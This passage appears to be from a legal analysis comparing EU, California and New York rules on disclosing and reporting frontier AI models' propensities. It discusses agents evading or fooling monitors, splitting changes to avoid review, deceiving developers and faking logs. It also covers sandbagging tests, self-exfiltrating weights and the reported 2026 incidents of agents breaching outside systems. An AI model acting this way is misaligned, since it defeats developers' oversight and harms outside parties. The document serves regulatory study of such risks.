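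The difference between California's and New York's wording may be smaller than it looks. California requires developers to implement and comply with their frameworks, which is difficult if a framework contains only aspirations, and SB 53 directs courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. New York's wording could still matter, because a company that publishes one framework for both states will have to meet New York's stricter standard.

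A more detailed framework does not necessarily cover more behaviour. A developer could spend several pages describing how it tests whether a model can evade oversight when instructed, without mentioning how often the model tries to. New York's wording does make it harder for a developer to avoid commitments by keeping its framework vague, because the developer must follow the details it publishes.

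New York could also add disclosure requirements later. The new office in the Department of Financial Services may make rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could conceivably require developers to publish how many runs support a claim about a model's behaviour. California did not give a comparable power to its Office of Emergency Services (OES), which receives the state's filings.

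### Confidential summaries on internal use

Neither law requires a transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally, but large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer chooses the other schedule and informs OES in writing, while in New York the office must agree to it.

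These summaries are the closest the state laws come to requiring a filing about propensities. If a company ran Agent B on its own code 10,000 times a day, about 50 undetected forbidden changes would enter its systems each day. If the company had assessed whether these could lead to a catastrophe, it would have to send the state a summary of the assessment, but neither law requires the summary to give the rate. The word "any" also suggests that a company might have nothing to send for a quarter in which it made no assessment, although its framework must say how it assesses internal risks, and it has to follow that framework.

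California and New York may receive more information than the AI Office does about models that never reach the market. Under the Code, a signatory writes a Model Report only for a model it intends to place on the market. The report must describe how the signatory has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but that internal use may have gone on for months before the report is written.

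The public won't see the summaries, because both states exempt them from their public-records laws and require the receiving office to limit who can read them. New York's exemption refers to assessments under section 1421, although the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, because the corresponding duty in California is in the section on transparency. Someone seeking the summaries might use it to argue that they aren't exempt, but New York's act separately requires a way to submit them confidentially.

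New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. SB 53 expressly allows officials to forward incident reports and employees' reports, but has no such provision for the summaries. A worrying pattern in a model's internal behaviour could therefore stay within California's OES unless it also appeared in one of the other documents.

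### Redactions and misleading statements

Both state laws let developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Measure 10.2 of the EU Code lets signatories remove material from the public summary without disclosing the removal, but the AI Office still gets the full Model Report.

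A developer could easily justify redacting the exact scenarios it uses to test whether its agent evades monitoring, because published scenarios could end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise the test. Removing the 0.5% rate would be harder to justify on safety grounds. The developer might call the rate a trade secret, but it would have to describe the redaction, and readers could then ask why the number was missing.

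Both laws also prohibit every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks either. The prohibition could apply to a blog post or an interview, because it isn't limited to transparency reports. It doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

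Suppose Agent B's developer announces that it "found no evidence" of the agent evading monitoring. If its tests had found the 0.5% rate, the statement would be false, and probably material if the evasion could contribute to a catastrophe. If it had run 300 tests and seen no evasion, the statement would be true but might still mislead readers who assumed that the tests could have found a rate of 0.5%. The developer's good faith would help it, but whether the statement was reasonable could depend on whether it had disclosed the number of tests.

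Publishing part of the evidence can also mislead. A company might give a false impression with correct numbers if it wrote that its agent was safe because the agent could evade the monitor in only 80% of instructed attempts, but left out a known rate in ordinary work. A company that made no claim about the behaviour would face less risk under this rule. The rule therefore affects how developers describe the dispositions they choose to discuss, but gives them little reason to discuss more.

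### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Developers usually put these disclosures in a system card, a document they publish at a model's release that describes its abilities, safeguards and test results. Under both state laws, developers can publish a system card instead of a separate transparency report.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports far more about dispositions than any of the three instruments clearly requires a company to publish. It compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the main measurements and the disclosure rules that could apply, assuming OpenAI offers Astra in the EU and Astra's training compute exceeded the threshold in the state laws. "Depends on framework" means that California requires a summary only if OpenAI made the test part of its catastrophic-risk assessment.

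| What the tests measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Model Report to the AI Office | Public report in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% | Yes | Depends on framework |
| Kept looking for a way past a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% | Yes | Depends on framework |
| Attacked an off-limits system when a hacking task was very hard | 55.4% | 0% | Yes | Depends on framework |
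| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% | Yes | Depends on framework |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% | Yes | Depends on framework |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office tasks, with the default rules on asking for confirmation | 8.0% | 3.0% | Arguable | Probably not |
| Received a high-severity flag in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% | Yes | More likely in the confidential summary |
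| Showed awareness of a test during that simulation | 2.8% | 9.6% | Yes, because it affects validity | No |
| Followed instructions about the form of its chain of thought | 16.1% | 60.9% | Yes, because it affects monitoring | No |

The last row measures a capability, and its figures are for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). The other rows mostly measure propensities. OpenAI built many of the tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't estimate how often customers will see it.

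The entries for the Model Report follow from Measure 7.3, which covers all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. Most of the tests concern deception, collusion or getting around restrictions, which are difficult to separate from loss of control. The Code did not require OpenAI to publish the individual figures. New York required nothing in September, because the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect.

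The California column is less certain because OpenAI separates alignment results from its Preparedness Framework assessment, which rates Astra's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If OpenAI organises its framework for California in the same way, it disclosed most of the alignment results voluntarily. But when OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, it adopted safeguards that made passing alignment evaluations a condition of internal use. It might therefore have to summarise at least those evaluations as a step taken to fulfil the framework.

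The simulated coding work is the card's best example of a propensity measurement. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce the next step. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. If the flags are independent, the plausible range for the true rate is about 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Five random samples of Astra's responses, the Code's minimum, would have had a 0.3% chance of including a flagged one. OpenAI describes four flagged cases in the card, including one in which Astra extracted a secret credential and used it to read messages.

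The monitor might account for some of the difference, however. OpenAI says it identified misalignment in Codex work by judging the model's chain of thought, and that Astra's chains of thought are shorter and contain less incriminating information. A monitor could therefore miss more of Astra's bad behaviour than of Sol's. Astra had about 57% fewer flags in cases where neither model showed awareness of a test, compared with 53% fewer overall, but this check uses the same written reasoning. Measure 7.5 gives reduced legibility as an example of what a Model Report should include, and officials would need that information to interpret the card's other results.

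The state laws require little disclosure about third parties, as the outside tests show. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol did so in 36 of 100. It also found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% to 50.6% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo had three days, while the Code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations, and it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A company could summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" by reporting the three days and leaving out Apollo's conclusion. The Code's Measure 7.4 would require a signatory to include Apollo's report in the Model Report if Apollo was one of its external evaluators and the report was available.

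The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. A summary that gave only the lower rate would omit that it depended on the more explicit instructions, and a customer whose instructions were vague might see a rate closer to 12%. The institute noted that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it wasn't clear how well either figure applied to real systems.

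OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short public summary released with the card, shows how much a high-level description can leave out. It reports that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" as Sol in more than 54,000 tasks and that its reasoning had become harder to monitor, but omits the number of flags, the rate of test awareness, and the results from Apollo and the AI Security Institute. This level of detail would probably be enough for a public summary under Measure 10.2, and may also satisfy the Californian duty to summarise results, since the Legislature set no minimum.

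Anthropic's cards also state conclusions in a form that would suit a summary. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic says that it had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk", and that Opus 5 shows "no new concerning alignment properties" and isn't more capable overall than Fable 5. This resembles the Code's comparison with a safe reference model. A signatory relying on that comparison would have to show in its Model Report that the model met the Code's conditions, but might need to give the public only the conclusion.

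Disclosure is also harder when a developer releases one model in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, covers two configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Under the EU Code, a Model Report must describe the versions that a signatory places on the market or uses, including differences in their mitigations and systemic risks. The state laws don't require a separate account of each version, so a developer could publish one summary for both unless a combined figure would mislead readers about one of them.

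OpenAI revised its card on 9 September, six days after publishing it. It added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model will be reliable in other settings, and it explained which tests it had built after training. When a signatory updates a Model Report with corrections like these, the Code requires a changelog. In California, a developer that left the original wording in place probably wouldn't have broken any rule, unless the wording was materially misleading and the developer couldn't show that it had been reasonable.

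## When an incident involving a model's behaviour must be reported

Model Reports and system cards rest mostly on tests, so they describe how a developer expects its model to behave. Incident-reporting rules apply once a model has done something wrong. Under the AI Act, a developer must report an event only if it leads to one of a few listed harms, however the model behaved. California and New York also focus mainly on harm, but they require a report when a model deceives its developer in a sufficiently dangerous way, even if no harm follows.

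### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
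- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 of the Code sets specific deadlines. A signatory must send an initial report within two days if its model's involvement led to the disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other harms covered. The time runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

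The duty to report does not depend on why the model behaved as it did. Suppose one of Agent B's 5,000 undetected changes a day deletes a hospital's allergy records, and a patient dies after a doctor prescribes the wrong drug. The developer has ten days to report. If the hospital restores the records from a backup that afternoon and nobody is hurt, the developer probably has nothing to report, even though the agent did the same thing.

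Some dispositions that are unlikely to count as systemic risks can still lead to serious incidents. If an employer broke EU equality law by using the biased recruitment tool from the earlier example, the developer of the underlying model would arguably have 15 days to report the infringement. Under the Code, harm to health includes mental harm, so a signatory might have to report that its sycophantic model had drawn a user into a severe delusion.

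The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, and the response. The signatory can later send a root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It can also wait to report any related pattern it has found in its monitoring. These two items reveal more about the model's propensities, and a regulator needs them to tell a one-off event from something the model does in one run out of 200.

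The signatory must add this information as it becomes available, in updates at least every four weeks, and send a complete final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code counts an incident as resolved only when the signatory has remedied the harm, if possible, and has taken measures to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Restoring the hospital's records would therefore not resolve the incident if the agent's habit of making such changes contributed to a systemic risk.

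Signatories must also look for incidents that nobody has reported to them. They have to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell customers and other third parties about any direct reporting channels. These duties apply throughout a model's life, including internal use before release.

### Exfiltration of model weights

The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches covers "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The glossary defines (self-)exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. But Article 3(49) of the AI Act doesn't list cybersecurity breaches among the harms that make an incident serious.

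Suppose an agent copies its own weights to a rented server, and the developer finds and deletes the copy within an hour. No one has been hurt and nothing has been damaged. Does the developer have to report it?

A provider could argue that it doesn't have to report a breach that causes none of the listed harms. Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and the glossary gives the Act's definition priority wherever the Act defines a term. On this view, the five-day limit only shortens the deadline for reporting a breach that also causes one of the listed harms. For example, the provider would have to report a breach that seriously damaged property within five days instead of 15.

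The opposing argument is that this reading gives the word "self-exfiltration" very little effect, since a model that copies itself may harm nobody at the time. Signatories have also agreed to read the Code in light of its purpose, and few events provide more evidence about the risk of losing control of a model. The loss of the weights might also count as serious harm to property, because they can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. This last argument is stronger when a rival has stolen the weights than when the developer deletes a stray copy within the hour.

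The narrower reading fits the Act better, because a voluntary code can't add to the list in Article 3(49). A signatory that relied on that reading and didn't report would still be taking a risk, because the Code names the event and the signatory uses the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Reporting is also less risky than it might be, because a recital states that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

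The same uncertainty affects an agent that attacks another company's computers without doing serious damage, because "cyberattacks" appear beside self-exfiltration in the text.

### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. For example, a model might make a forbidden change that would have shut down part of a power grid if an operator hadn't noticed it in time. Signatories don't have to send a separate report about a near miss, and no deadline applies.

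Signatories must still consider near misses when they identify risks and update Model Reports. They must also reassess their whole framework if near misses involving their own or similar models suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable.

The AI Office therefore learns of near misses indirectly, through an updated Model Report or a report on a later incident that did cause harm. That incident report must cover connected patterns, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". A signatory could see 200 near misses, judge that they didn't affect its case, and not tell the AI Office about them until a later incident caused harm.

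The definition also leaves unclear which events count as near misses. Each of Agent B's 5,000 daily changes "could have" caused a serious incident, even if the chance was only one in a million. A signatory that counted them all would have nearly two million near misses a year, while one that counted only cases where a person stepped in at the last moment might have three. The Code doesn't set a probability at which a possible accident becomes a near miss, so the difference between the two totals would depend more on how the signatories count than on how their models behave.

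### Injury and catastrophe in the state laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the same words. Three of them require actual harm:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights, if death or bodily injury results
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised

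One victim is enough and the injury doesn't have to be serious, but someone has to be hurt. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and used them for a year without hurting anyone, neither state would require the developer to report the theft under this heading. The same is true if an agent copies itself to an outside server. The theft would become reportable if someone later used the stolen weights to attack a hospital, a patient died, and the developer learned of the connection.

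Under the provision on catastrophic harm, an accident that killed ten people probably wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk materialising, because the laws set the threshold at more than 50 people. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers only foreseeable risks, so a developer could argue that it excludes a disaster nobody could have foreseen, though a court would probably look for a way to reject that argument.

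Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "loss of control", so it isn't clear when an accident involving a model qualifies. For example, an agent that adjusts the doses of a hospital's drug pumps might misread a patient's weight and injure the patient by giving too much of a drug. It isn't clear whether this would count as loss of control if the nurses could have stopped the agent at any time but none of them was watching.

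The Code's definition of loss of control wouldn't fit this accident very well, because the nurses could always stop the agent. The legislative history of SB 53 supports a broader meaning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its September 2025 analysis, describes loss-of-control scenarios as ones in which models "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer", which fits the pump accident. Under the heading "Loss of control", the committee also describes a program that scored points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles, and models that cheated at chess by hacking their opponent.

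Under the broad meaning, developers would have to tell the states about almost any injury caused by an unsupervised agent, including many ordinary accidents. Under the narrow one, they would have to report only models that people had tried and failed to stop. A developer in doubt could report the accident anyway, since the laws don't penalise unnecessary reports.

### A model that deceives its developer

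The remaining kind of critical safety incident does not require harm. It occurs when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must take place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Readers who rely on summaries may miss this clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law-firm note, lists only the three harmful kinds of critical safety incident. It also describes reporting as a duty of large frontier developers, but the statute imposes it on every frontier developer. A forum post, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, quotes the clause accurately in its detailed section, but its short summary mentions weight theft without saying that it counts only if someone is hurt.

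Every part of the clause has to be satisfied before a developer must report.

Neither law defines **deceptive techniques**. An agent clearly uses one if it labels a forbidden change "spelling correction" so that the monitor lets it through. A harder case is an agent that knows the monitor examines only large changes and splits a forbidden change into ten small ones, because it hides what it is doing without lying. The developer could check the agent's chain of thought for a reason, or run the same tasks with the monitor switched off. If the agent splits its changes just as often without the monitor, this is probably just its usual way of working.

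The deception must be against the developer. An agent that works on its developer's own code and fools the developer's monitor clearly meets this condition. If a bank buys the agent and it fools a monitor that the bank set up, it has deceived a customer. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades the control of its "developer or user", but the deception clause mentions only the developer, which suggests that the Legislature left users out on purpose. Many cases will be mixed, because a developer may also monitor what its customers' agents do. The developer would then need to find out who ran the monitor, who relied on it, and whether the agent's false statements reached its own staff or systems.

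This condition excludes much of what a model might do. The sales assistant that lies to customers about when an offer ends isn't covered, however often it lies, and neither is a model that manipulates millions of users, unless it also deceives the company that made it.

**To subvert controls or monitoring.** Switching off a log and filling the gap with false entries would qualify. An unsuccessful attempt probably would too, because the clause covers a model that uses deception "to subvert" controls and doesn't require the controls to fail. This matters because developers mostly learn about the attempts that fail. In the invented example, Agent B tries to make a forbidden change in about 6,250 of its million runs a day. The monitor catches 1,250 of these, and the developer may never hear about the other 5,000.

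An agent that claims to have run tests when it hasn't is a borderline case. It has deceived its developer, but possibly only to appear to have finished the job. Arguably, though, code review is a control, and a false test result defeats it. The word "to" seems to require some kind of purpose, which is hard to prove for a model. Evidence could come from its written reasoning or from experiments. For example, if the agent reports false results mainly when told that a reviewer will reject unfinished work, that suggests it is trying to get past the reviewer.

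**The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** This clearly exempts the test in which Agent B fools the monitor in 80% of runs after testers tell it to, but not Agent B's ordinary work for the company. Without the exemption, developers would have to report the results of tests that look for deception, and would have a reason to run fewer of them.

The exemption depends on the evaluation's purpose, so it doesn't cover every test. Suppose a developer is measuring how well a model can hack, and the model disguises its network traffic to escape the test environment. The developer designed that evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff, so on a literal reading the exemption doesn't apply and the developer may have to report what happened. It is less clear whether the exemption covers open-ended tests, because their purpose is to bring out whatever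 the model might do. Training isn't an evaluation in the ordinary sense, so a model that learns to deceive the program grading its work could also fall outside the exemption.

The exemption also doesn't depend on whether the model believes it is being tested. If a model deceives its developer during real work because it mistakes the work for a test, the exemption doesn't apply. The best evidence that a run was an evaluation would be a test plan that the developer wrote beforehand. A company that decided afterwards that a week of internal use had been an evaluation would have a weak case.

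**Materially increased catastrophic risk** is the most demanding condition, and the laws don't specify what the risk must have increased from. The condition would clearly be met if a model with strong hacking skills, which its developer had judged to be honest, spent weeks secretly collecting passwords to industrial control systems. An agent that hides one harmless change to an internal script from its monitor is a borderline case, because the evidence that it will fool the monitor could be significant if the developer's whole case for the agent's safety relies on that monitor.

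The natural baseline for judging whether risk has materially increased is the developer's earlier estimate. Suppose Agent B's developer ran 30,000 tests before release and found no forbidden changes, so it assumed a rate of at most 0.01%, or 100 undetected changes in a million runs a day. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk is at most about 3.6% (1 − e^(−0.0365)). The developer then checks the agent's real work and finds that the rate is 0.5%, or 5,000 changes a day, which raises the yearly risk to about 84%. Almost everyone would call this a material increase.

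Suppose instead that the developer had measured the 0.5% rate before release and accepted the risk. When it finds the same behaviour in real work, it can argue that the risk has not increased. On this reading, a developer that knew its model was deceptive has less to report than one that found out after release. A regulator could reply that the baseline should be the risk from a model that doesn't deceive its developer, which would make both cases reportable. Either reading fits the text, but the second makes more sense for a reporting duty, since under the first a developer could avoid reports by predicting a high rate of deception before release.

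Whichever baseline applies, a developer deciding whether it has to report needs to know what the model did, how often the model is likely to repeat it, and what the model could achieve by doing so. If a weak model lies about its work, that doesn't demonstrate much risk of mass harm, because the model isn't capable of causing it.

### Why this clause needs no harm

Reports in the other categories come too late for some purposes. The Assembly committee said the reporting system aims to deal with potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". Reporting a death can help to prevent later ones, but a model that hides its actions can be reported before anyone has died.

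Deception also makes it harder to tell whether harm has occurred. Developers normally rely on monitoring to detect damage, so if an agent has been fooling the monitor, a finding of no damage is unreliable. A rule that required reports only after known harm would depend on that same monitoring. To justify the bill's rules on internal use, the committee quoted a state working group of experts, who warned that capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives", including by getting round oversight.

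The New York State Legislature's findings justify reporting differently, on the grounds that it lets the government monitor effectively if "advanced capabilities emerge" that threaten the public. This reason fits the thresholds better than the incidents, since a capability alone doesn't trigger any incident category in either law.

The condition about catastrophic risk limits which incidents must be reported, partly as the requirement of harm does in the other categories. A company that checked 1,000 of Agent B's runs each day would find about five hidden changes a day, and without the condition it might have to send the state 1,800 reports a year. But the condition also leaves the developer to judge whether a deception demonstrated an increase in risk, and so whether officials hear about it. A developer that has never assessed how its model's behaviour could lead to a catastrophe will find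 it easy to conclude that there was no increase.

### How the wording narrowed

An earlier version of SB 53, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, defined reportable incidents more broadly. Developers would have had to report any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and a loss of control even if it only damaged property. The deception clause already exempted evaluations, but it had no condition about catastrophic risk, so developers would also have had to report an agent that disguised a trivial change.

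At that hearing, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add a fifth category, for when a model first reaches one of its developer's thresholds for dangerous capability or catastrophic risk. The Legislature left this category out of the final law. As a result, a model can trigger an incident report under SB 53 by deceiving its developer but not by becoming more capable, even though the developer's thresholds concern only capabilities.

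The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations had called the definitions in the July text "vague and contradictory", and said developers couldn't be expected to report incidents in systems they didn't control. They also wanted more time to investigate. By September, when the committee published its second analysis, the weight-theft and loss-of-control categories required death or bodily injury, and the deception clause had gained its condition about risk. The committee listed the limit to events "that actually result in harm" among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. It didn't record who had asked for the change to the deception clause.

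In July, the committee had also quoted the working group, which argued for incident reporting by pointing out that reporting systems in other industries collect "near misses, and other unforeseen hazards". Under the final text, however, a near miss is reportable only if it involves a model deceiving its developer.

New York started from a different definition. The first RAISE Act, which S8828 repealed, required large developers to report "safety incidents". These included any known case of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Four kinds of event also counted even without harm, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. One of these events was a model autonomously behaving in a way that no user had requested, which is close to what the Code means by a propensity. The table compares the three versions.

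| Event | SB 53 in July 2025 | First RAISE Act | Current text in both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or escape of weights | Always | If it shows increased risk | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury or property damage | Only as a failure of controls that shows increased risk | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert monitoring | Always, except in a test for it | Only as unrequested behaviour or a failure of controls that shows increased risk | If it shows materially increased risk, except in a test for it |
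| Other unrequested behaviour | No | If it shows increased risk | Only through one of the harm categories |
| First crossing of a capability threshold | Proposed | No | No |

The last change in New York matters most for dispositions. Suppose a company asks the software agent to repair a website, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to fetch a file it needs, recording every step in its log. Under the first RAISE Act, a large developer would have had to report this if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the current text the developer doesn't have to, because there was no deception and no injury, though the clause may cover a similar break-in that the agent tried to hide.

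That makes some sense, because a developer can see open misbehaviour and correct it, while concealment makes a disposition hard to manage. But the first Act's test was about risk, and an agent that breaks into other companies' computers whenever it needs a file may pose plenty of risk even if it always admits it. The amended law is broader in one respect, because it also applies to smaller frontier developers.

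California added its condition about "materially increased" risk after New York's legislature had passed a bill with a similar one. California's drafters may have borrowed it, but the committee's analyses don't show that they did.

### Deception in the Code

Of the three instruments, only the Code has a legal definition of deception, and that definition isn't connected to a reporting duty. The Code's glossary largely keeps the third draft's definition, which covers behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", including deliberate underperformance in tests.

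This is wider than the states' clause in most respects. It covers deceiving anyone, including users, and doesn't require a link to a catastrophe. It is narrower in that the false beliefs must be systematic, whereas a model might meet the states' conditions by deceiving its developer once. But a signatory that finds its model deceiving people has to report it as an incident only if the deception leads to one of the harms in Article 3(49). Otherwise, the signatory could still have to do a new risk assessment and update its Model Report.

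The rules can apply differently to the same case of sandbagging. Suppose a model scores 20% on a test of biological weapons knowledge, then 85% after the developer fine-tunes it on similar questions. The model's chain of thought from the original test mentions that a high score might lead to restrictions. In the EU, this isn't a serious incident because nobody has been harmed, but the signatory would have to update its Model Report because the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

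In California, the developer might have 15 days to report the incident. The model misled its developer to defeat a test that determines which safeguards apply. That test was designed to measure knowledge, so the exemption for tests of deception seems not to apply. The developer also now knows that the model could help with a weapon, after believing it could not, which looks like a material increase in the risk. The main doubt would be whether the model scored low deliberately. A higher score after fine-tuning can also mean that the developer's first attempt at elicitation was poor, so the model's written reasoning would be important evidence.

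### Deadlines

The table sets out when developers must send a first report. New York's deadlines will apply from 1 January 2027.

| Event | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Exfiltration of weights | 5 days, if it counts as a serious incident | 15 days, if it causes death or bodily injury | 72 hours, on the same condition |
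| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if weight theft, loss of control or a catastrophe caused it | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Deceiving the developer, without harm | None | 15 days, if it meets every condition | 72 hours, on the same condition |
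| Near miss, without deception | None | None | None |
| Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The 24-hour report goes to the authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police. A developer might have to make this report if its model was changing a dam's settings and hiding the changes from the developer. The Assembly committee expected California developers to send OES the ordinary report as well.

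New York's deadline is shorter than California's and has a clearer starting point. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to "establish a reasonable belief" that one has. In California, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section, the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. These starting points will usually be much the same for a death, but they could differ for deception, because the developer may see a false log entry weeks before it understands why the agent wrote it.

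Suppose an engineer finds the false entry on a Monday and the security team concludes on Thursday that the agent was hiding a serious attempt to collect passwords. New York would require a report by Sunday. California would allow at least 15 days from that Thursday, and the developer might argue that it hadn't discovered an incident until it had finished analysing the effect on catastrophic risk. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies were still asking for more flexibility, because a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. Both states' laws let developers amend a report later.

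The reports required by California and New York are short. They give the date, why the incident qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Unlike a signatory to the Code, the developer doesn't have to analyse the root cause or look for a pattern. However, to explain why an incident qualifies under the deception clause, the developer has to describe how the model deceived it and why that increased the risk, so even a short report would contain some evidence about the model's disposition.

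California also encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below its computing threshold, but doesn't require it. New York's law neither requires nor encourages such reports, even when a smaller model deceives its developer.

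## Applying the reporting rules to the agent incidents of 2026

California's duty to report critical safety incidents took effect on 1 January 2026. By that summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had entered computer systems that their developers did not intend them to access, and lawyers disagreed about whether the companies had to report the intrusions. Four events raise most of the difficult questions.

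### The four events

**Hugging Face, July.** Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several of its models could hack, and these models had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. OpenAI meant the agents to work without internet access and, for many tasks, without contact with each other. The agents got around both restrictions, and from 9 July they attacked outside systems to look for the answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and login credentials. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

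Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that the agents had set up, and about 700 joined the attack. It also reports METR's finding that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

In June, an OpenAI agent accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post about the AI Office's response to such incidents, mentions it as a case in the blog's tracker of OpenAI's agents.

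On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, as CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* reported. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests went back to April and Anthropic had misconfigured them. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

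**Training run, 20 September.** The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run got past limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had disclosed the event by 25 September.

The table shows how the definitions apply to these facts. "Disputed" means the wording or the known facts would support either answer. The RAISE Act rows are hypothetical because the act was not yet in force.

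| Element | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Three organisations | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: a model on the EU market | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Not met |
| AI Act: a harm listed in Article 3(49) | Disputed | Not met | Disputed | Not met |
| **Serious incident in the EU?** | Arguably yes | Probably not | Arguable | Probably not |
| SB 53: death, injury or catastrophe | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
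| SB 53: deceiving the developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Disputed | Not met | Not met | Disputed |
| SB 53: outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | Disputed | Met | Disputed | Met |
| SB 53: materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Not met | Disputed | Disputed |
| **Critical safety incident in California?** | Arguable | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| RAISE Act: a model developed, deployed or operating in New York | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
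| RAISE Act: the four SB 53 elements | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| **Critical safety incident in New York?** | Arguable | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

Several of these entries could change if an injury comes to light or an agent turns out to have hidden more than its developer realised.

### Deceiving the developer or only disobeying it

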